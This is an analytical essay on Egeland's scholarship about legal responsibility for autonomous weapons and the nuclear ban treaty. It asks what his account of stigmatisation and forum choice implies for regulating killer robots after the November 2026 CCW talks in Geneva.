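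Their argument gives Egeland's claim some substance in the case where nothing has gone wrong. Programmers could build in mercy, for instance by instructing the weapon to spare anyone who is unarmed. That would save the man at the stream, but it would be another rule made in advance, and they want someone to be free to go beyond the rules. Their argument is primarily moral. They find some legal support for requiring human control in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law, which suggests that IHL does not plainly demand a human decision for every attack.

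### A ban, a duty of control or new law

In his abstract, Egeland mentions a ban only as something others want, and he endorses no remedy. His argument doesn't imply a particular one either. If existing law presupposes responsible humans, states could forbid weapons that remove human responsibility, require that humans stay in control, or rewrite the law so that it no longer depends on that assumption.

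The responsibility gap alone is a weak reason for a ban. McDougall points out that states can amend international criminal law to close the gap, so its existence does not settle whether they should prohibit the weapons. But an amendment that convicted operators for negligence could make scapegoats of people who were not really at fault. Geoffrey Corn would instead charge the officials who procured the weapon, and Neha Jain the commander who authorised it for the operation, if they had failed to take proper care. Hin-Yan Liu compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, whom international criminal law does not hold responsible for their crimes. The law bars adults from bringing children into war, and Liu thinks the wrong lies in introducing fighters who cannot be responsible. All these proposals would encourage caution before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Corn's and Jain's would still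 leave nobody to convict for the trader's death, because everyone in that case had taken proper care.

Hellestveit fears that new law would go beyond liability. She foresees one set of rules for battles between humans, another for humans against machines and a third for machines against machines. The rules of combat would then be far more detailed and problematic than they are now.

A duty of human control fits Egeland's argument best, because it would keep the law's assumption true instead of replacing it. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* defends a version of this duty that would prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop but allow some with the human on the loop, under restrictive conditions. Much would depend on what counted as control. Bo cites press reports about Lavender, an AI system that marks people as targets for human approval. One source said he would spend about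 twenty seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. If a treaty accepted that as control, prosecutors could charge the person who approved the target, even though he had judged very little about the attack.

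## What does his work on the nuclear ban suggest for autonomous weapons?

Egeland has published very little on how states should regulate autonomous weapons. In the abstract of his 2016 article on military robots, he presents them as an issue for the disarmament community but recommends no policy. *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (2021), in which he tries to explain why nuclear diplomacy achieves so little, does not mention military robots. Neither does his 2016 article with Gro Nystuen on nuclear weapons and humanitarian law. In his doctoral thesis, *The Road to Prohibition* (2017), he compares the campaign for a nuclear ban with the earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, but not with the concurrent campaign against killer robots.

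Any lessons for autonomous weapons have to be inferred from Egeland's nuclear work, and he has not endorsed them. That work is still relevant because it deals with whether to make a treaty without the states that most want the weapons, a choice that opponents of autonomous weapons now face.

### A gap in the law

Nystuen and Egeland (2016), in *A ‘Legal Gap’?*, applied to nuclear weapons the same rules on attack that Egeland applied to robots. They concluded that IHL would prohibit using nuclear weapons "in almost all conceivable scenarios", but they could not rule out exceptions. Stephen Schwebel, a judge at the International Court of Justice, had argued in 1996 that a nuclear strike on a submarine far out at sea might well be lawful. Nystuen and Egeland replied that such a strike could still violate the separate rule protecting combatants from superfluous suffering. But as long as no treaty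 bans nuclear weapons by name, a government can argue that its own case is the exception. States have banned biological and chemical weapons outright, and Nystuen and Egeland thought it reasonable to call the lack of a similar ban on nuclear weapons a legal gap.

John Burroughs and Peter Weiss had already rejected that description in Arms Control Today's *Legal Gap or Compliance Gap?* They argued that using nuclear weapons was already unlawful and that the real gap was the nuclear powers' failure to disarm as promised. Anderson (2016), in *Limited and Lawful Hammers*, objected from the opposite side, arguing that not every possible use of a nuclear weapon would be a catastrophe. A reply on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016) agreed with Nystuen and Egeland that the gap was in the law and not only in compliance.

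Schwebel's submarine example closely resembles Schmitt and Thurnher's case for autonomous weapons in empty desert or on the high seas. If Egeland's reasoning about nuclear weapons also applies here, the difficulty of using autonomous weapons lawfully does not amount to a ban on them, and states that want a ban will have to write one. It does not follow that they should. Nystuen and Egeland found the lack of a nuclear ban troubling because of the scale of the harm, and some autonomous weapons, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, do no harm on that scale.

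### A ban without the nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) forbids every party to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for it and one, the Netherlands, voted against. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the talks. To explain why so many governments worked on a treaty that the nuclear powers would ignore, Egeland starts with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT implicitly lets five states keep nuclear weapons for an unspecified time and forbids all other parties to acquire them. In return, Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. According to Egeland, the other states could accept this inequality only because it was supposed to be temporary.

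On Egeland's account, states without nuclear weapons lost patience between 2010 and 2015. In March 2013, 128 governments met in Oslo to discuss what nuclear explosions do to people. The five recognised nuclear powers stayed away and called the meeting a distraction. Almost everyone Egeland interviewed thought the boycott had helped the movement, because the nuclear powers had treated the other governments as not worth talking to. A second conference in Mexico drew 146 states. At a third, in Vienna in December 2014, Austria issued a pledge to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons, which more than 120 states later endorsed. The humanitarian argument was partly tactical. One official told Egeland that the idea of a ban had come first and the humanitarian initiative had followed as the reason for it.

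Stigmatisation means making a weapon, and those who rely on it, seem illegitimate, so that possessing or using it is politically damaging. In 2016 Russia told the UN General Assembly that the five recognised powers held their weapons "with absolute legitimacy". The TPNW contradicts that claim by applying the same rule to every state. Campaigners next targeted the nuclear powers' allies, whose support makes the arsenals look respectable. A treaty gives activists in those countries something specific to ask their governments to sign. The Dutch parliament had already compelled its government to attend the talks. If enough allies signed, a nuclear-armed government could no longer say that it kept its weapons to reassure them. The theory is that nuclear weapons would eventually bring so little prestige that giving them up would become politically possible.

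Egeland borrows the term "subversive overconformism" for the ban movement's method. The nuclear powers had always said they wanted a world without nuclear weapons. The ban's supporters took them at their word and wrote the treaty, and the nuclear powers then had to oppose it openly and press their allies not to join.

He thinks a world in which nuclear weapons are illegitimate is more likely to disarm, if one accepts that politics follows from culture and norms. He doesn't claim that the treaty can force anyone to dismantle a warhead. In the thesis he offers some evidence for his view. The four states that have given up nuclear weapons, South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, all had no right to them under the NPT. But three of the four had inherited their weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, and Egeland accepts that other factors contributed. Four years later, in *A theory of nuclear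 disarmament*, Egeland (2021) still found that "surprisingly little effort has been devoted to systematically theorizing its drivers".

### Why the forum matters

NPT review conferences try to adopt their final documents by consensus, and Egeland thinks this has protected the nuclear powers. In 2000, states worried about the NPT's survival agreed on 13 "practical steps" towards disarmament. The nuclear powers did not carry them out, and the 2005 conference ended without agreement. In 2010, the same worry led states to make largely the same commitments, and the 2015 conference also failed. He thinks the successes did as much damage as the failures, because each new document let the nuclear powers claim to be acting in good faith.

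In 2015, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada blocked the final document over a plan for a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction that Israel could not accept. This served Israel, which has never joined the NPT and so could not block the document itself.

Diplomats may also water down a proposal before anyone has objected to it. Egeland's example is Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, who in the 1960s asked Congress for more nuclear weapons than he thought necessary because he believed he would lose his credibility if he asked for fewer. A negotiator who reasons like this may overestimate what the veto-holder would have refused.

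Supporters of the nuclear ban avoided the problem by going to the General Assembly, which decides by majority. Some of them had secretly hoped that the 2015 conference would fail, since that would strengthen their case for leaving. In 2016 the Assembly voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to open negotiations. The talks took four weeks, and there was little to negotiate because the opponents were absent. According to Egeland, states had never before adopted an instrument of disarmament or humanitarian law against the express wishes of all the major powers.

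### What the critics answer

Heather Williams, whom Egeland quotes in his thesis, argued that a ban would deepen the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states and damage the NPT. Egeland replies that more states and delegates attended the NPT's preparatory meeting in 2017 than the one in 2012. He also defends polarisation itself. At the 1985 review conference, non-aligned states accepted a weak compromise on nuclear testing and got nothing in return. In 1990 they refused to compromise, and negotiations on the test-ban treaty began three years later. But the Cold War was ending in those years, which could explain the talks at least as well as the refusal does.

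Stigma may also work on the wrong governments. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2017), liberal democracies would be more open to such pressure than other states, and North Korea seemed the most impervious. Sauer and Reveraert (2018) examined whether the TPNW can stigmatise the nuclear-armed states and their allies at all.

In *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*, a review of *The Struggle for Abolition*, the political scientist Egel (2025) raises a different difficulty. Egeland argues in the book that disarmament diplomacy is partly a contest over prestige, justice and mutual recognition. Egel finds this persuasive, but warns that states seeking recognition may undervalue real progress that the great powers make without them, and overvalue measures that change little except their own standing. She also asks why Sweden, for decades a leading advocate of disarmament, stayed out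 of the TPNW and later joined NATO. Its wish for recognition had apparently not been met, so recognition alone cannot explain when a state takes up disarmament or drops it. She adds that the leading nuclear powers now seem less responsive to international norms than before. If she is right, stigma has become less effective since 2017.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The CCW held its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, three months after the UN and the Red Cross issued an appeal on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. But all 128 parties had to agree, and Russia objected. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the conference ended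 on 21 November, after an all-night session, by asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The CCW had not produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian.

The United States had also opposed stronger terms, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028.

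This outcome resembles the NPT documents of 2000 and 2010 more than the failure of 2015. If Egeland's analysis applies to the CCW, the weak mandate may be worse for the campaigners than no mandate. Opponents of a treaty can now say they are taking part in a process, and undecided governments have a reason to wait for 2028. Egeland wrote in his thesis that a negotiating body with 65 veto players was "extremely unlikely to function well", and the CCW has almost twice as many.

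The obvious inference is that supporters of a ban should pursue it outside the CCW. States made both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties that way, and supporters could now use the General Assembly. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Russia, Belarus and North Korea), but the resolution set up consultations, not treaty negotiations. Many governments that voted for talks might not vote for a ban. Still, the states that would have to organise such a move have done it before. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico were among the six original sponsors of the resolution that opened the nuclear ban negotiations.

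Burroughs and Weiss's objection to the nuclear ban would also apply to autonomous weapons. They held that disarmament works only if the armed states take part in negotiating it. A treaty made without Russia and the United States would not bind them and could influence them only through stigma.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In Egeland's analysis, the supporters of the TPNW were united by resentment of their subordinate place in the legal hierarchy around nuclear weapons, rather than by a shared humanitarian outlook. Egypt backed the nuclear initiative without having ratified the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions or chemical weapons, while several European champions of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties opposed it. No treaty creates a similar hierarchy for autonomous weapons by reserving them for five states. Opponents have also mostly attended the talks on autonomous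 weapons and weakened them from inside, which gives other governments less of a shared grievance to unite them.

The lack of a hierarchy could also help, since a government can support a ban without challenging its own alliance. Belgium, which hosts American nuclear weapons, stayed away from the 2017 negotiations but was one of the seven leaders in Geneva. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, was among the first states to call for a ban on killer robots. The coalition against autonomous weapons might therefore be broader than the one behind the TPNW, though perhaps less determined.

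Autonomous weapons would be much harder to define than nuclear weapons. Delegates in 2017 could ban nuclear weapons without arguing at length over what they are. Autonomy is a function many different weapons may have, and in the South Korean sentry gun it depended on a setting. Negotiators would have to decide whether a treaty covered missile defences, loitering drones that look for radars, or a weapon whose operator has a second to object. Such questions would take up much of the negotiation, and the states that know most about the technology might not take part.

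Checking compliance would be harder for the same reason. Inspectors can in principle count warheads and watch their destruction, and Egeland works on how they might do it. They could also count drones, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an army could change the software after the inspectors left.

The largest difference between nuclear and autonomous weapons is probably their military use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a government that renounces them gives up a threat and a symbol, but nothing that its troops use in battle. Armies want autonomous weapons for ordinary fighting. Egeland's strategy is to reduce the prestige of nuclear weapons, and he doubts that they give their owners much coercive power. Reducing the prestige of autonomous weapons would not make them less useful to a commander whose drones keep losing contact. If the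 Carnegie paper is right about which governments respond to stigma, democracies would also feel the pressure first, and they could reasonably fear fighting an enemy that had ignored it.

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2020) came to a similar conclusion by comparing the campaign against killer robots with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They argue that a strategy modelled on the earlier successes is unlikely to work because it does not suit the problem of autonomy. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly had to describe harm that has not happened yet, whereas surgeons could show delegates what a landmine does to a leg, and people harmed by nuclear testing spoke at the Vienna conference.

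In *Who stole disarmament?*, Egeland (2020) makes a related criticism of his own field. He attacks the belief that nuclear disarmament will resume if governments return to the methods of the late 1980s and 1990s, calling it nostalgia "for a past that never was". He was defending new approaches, such as stigmatisation, against traditional arms control. But campaigners can become nostalgic about the landmine treaty too, and his warning against relying on a familiar formula would apply to them.

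His work might be better applied to stigmatising a practice than a class of weapon. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers did roughly this. It banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently but let armies keep using lasers to measure distance. States could likewise prohibit machines of any kind from attacking people unless a human has judged the attack, without restricting missile defence. This would also suit the method of taking governments at their word, since they already agree that IHL governs autonomous weapons. If Egeland was right in 2016 that IHL presupposes a responsible human, such a treaty would spell out what they have already accepted, much as he says the TPNW extends norms found in older treaties. Negotiators would still have to agree how much judgement a person must exercise before an attack counts as a human decision.
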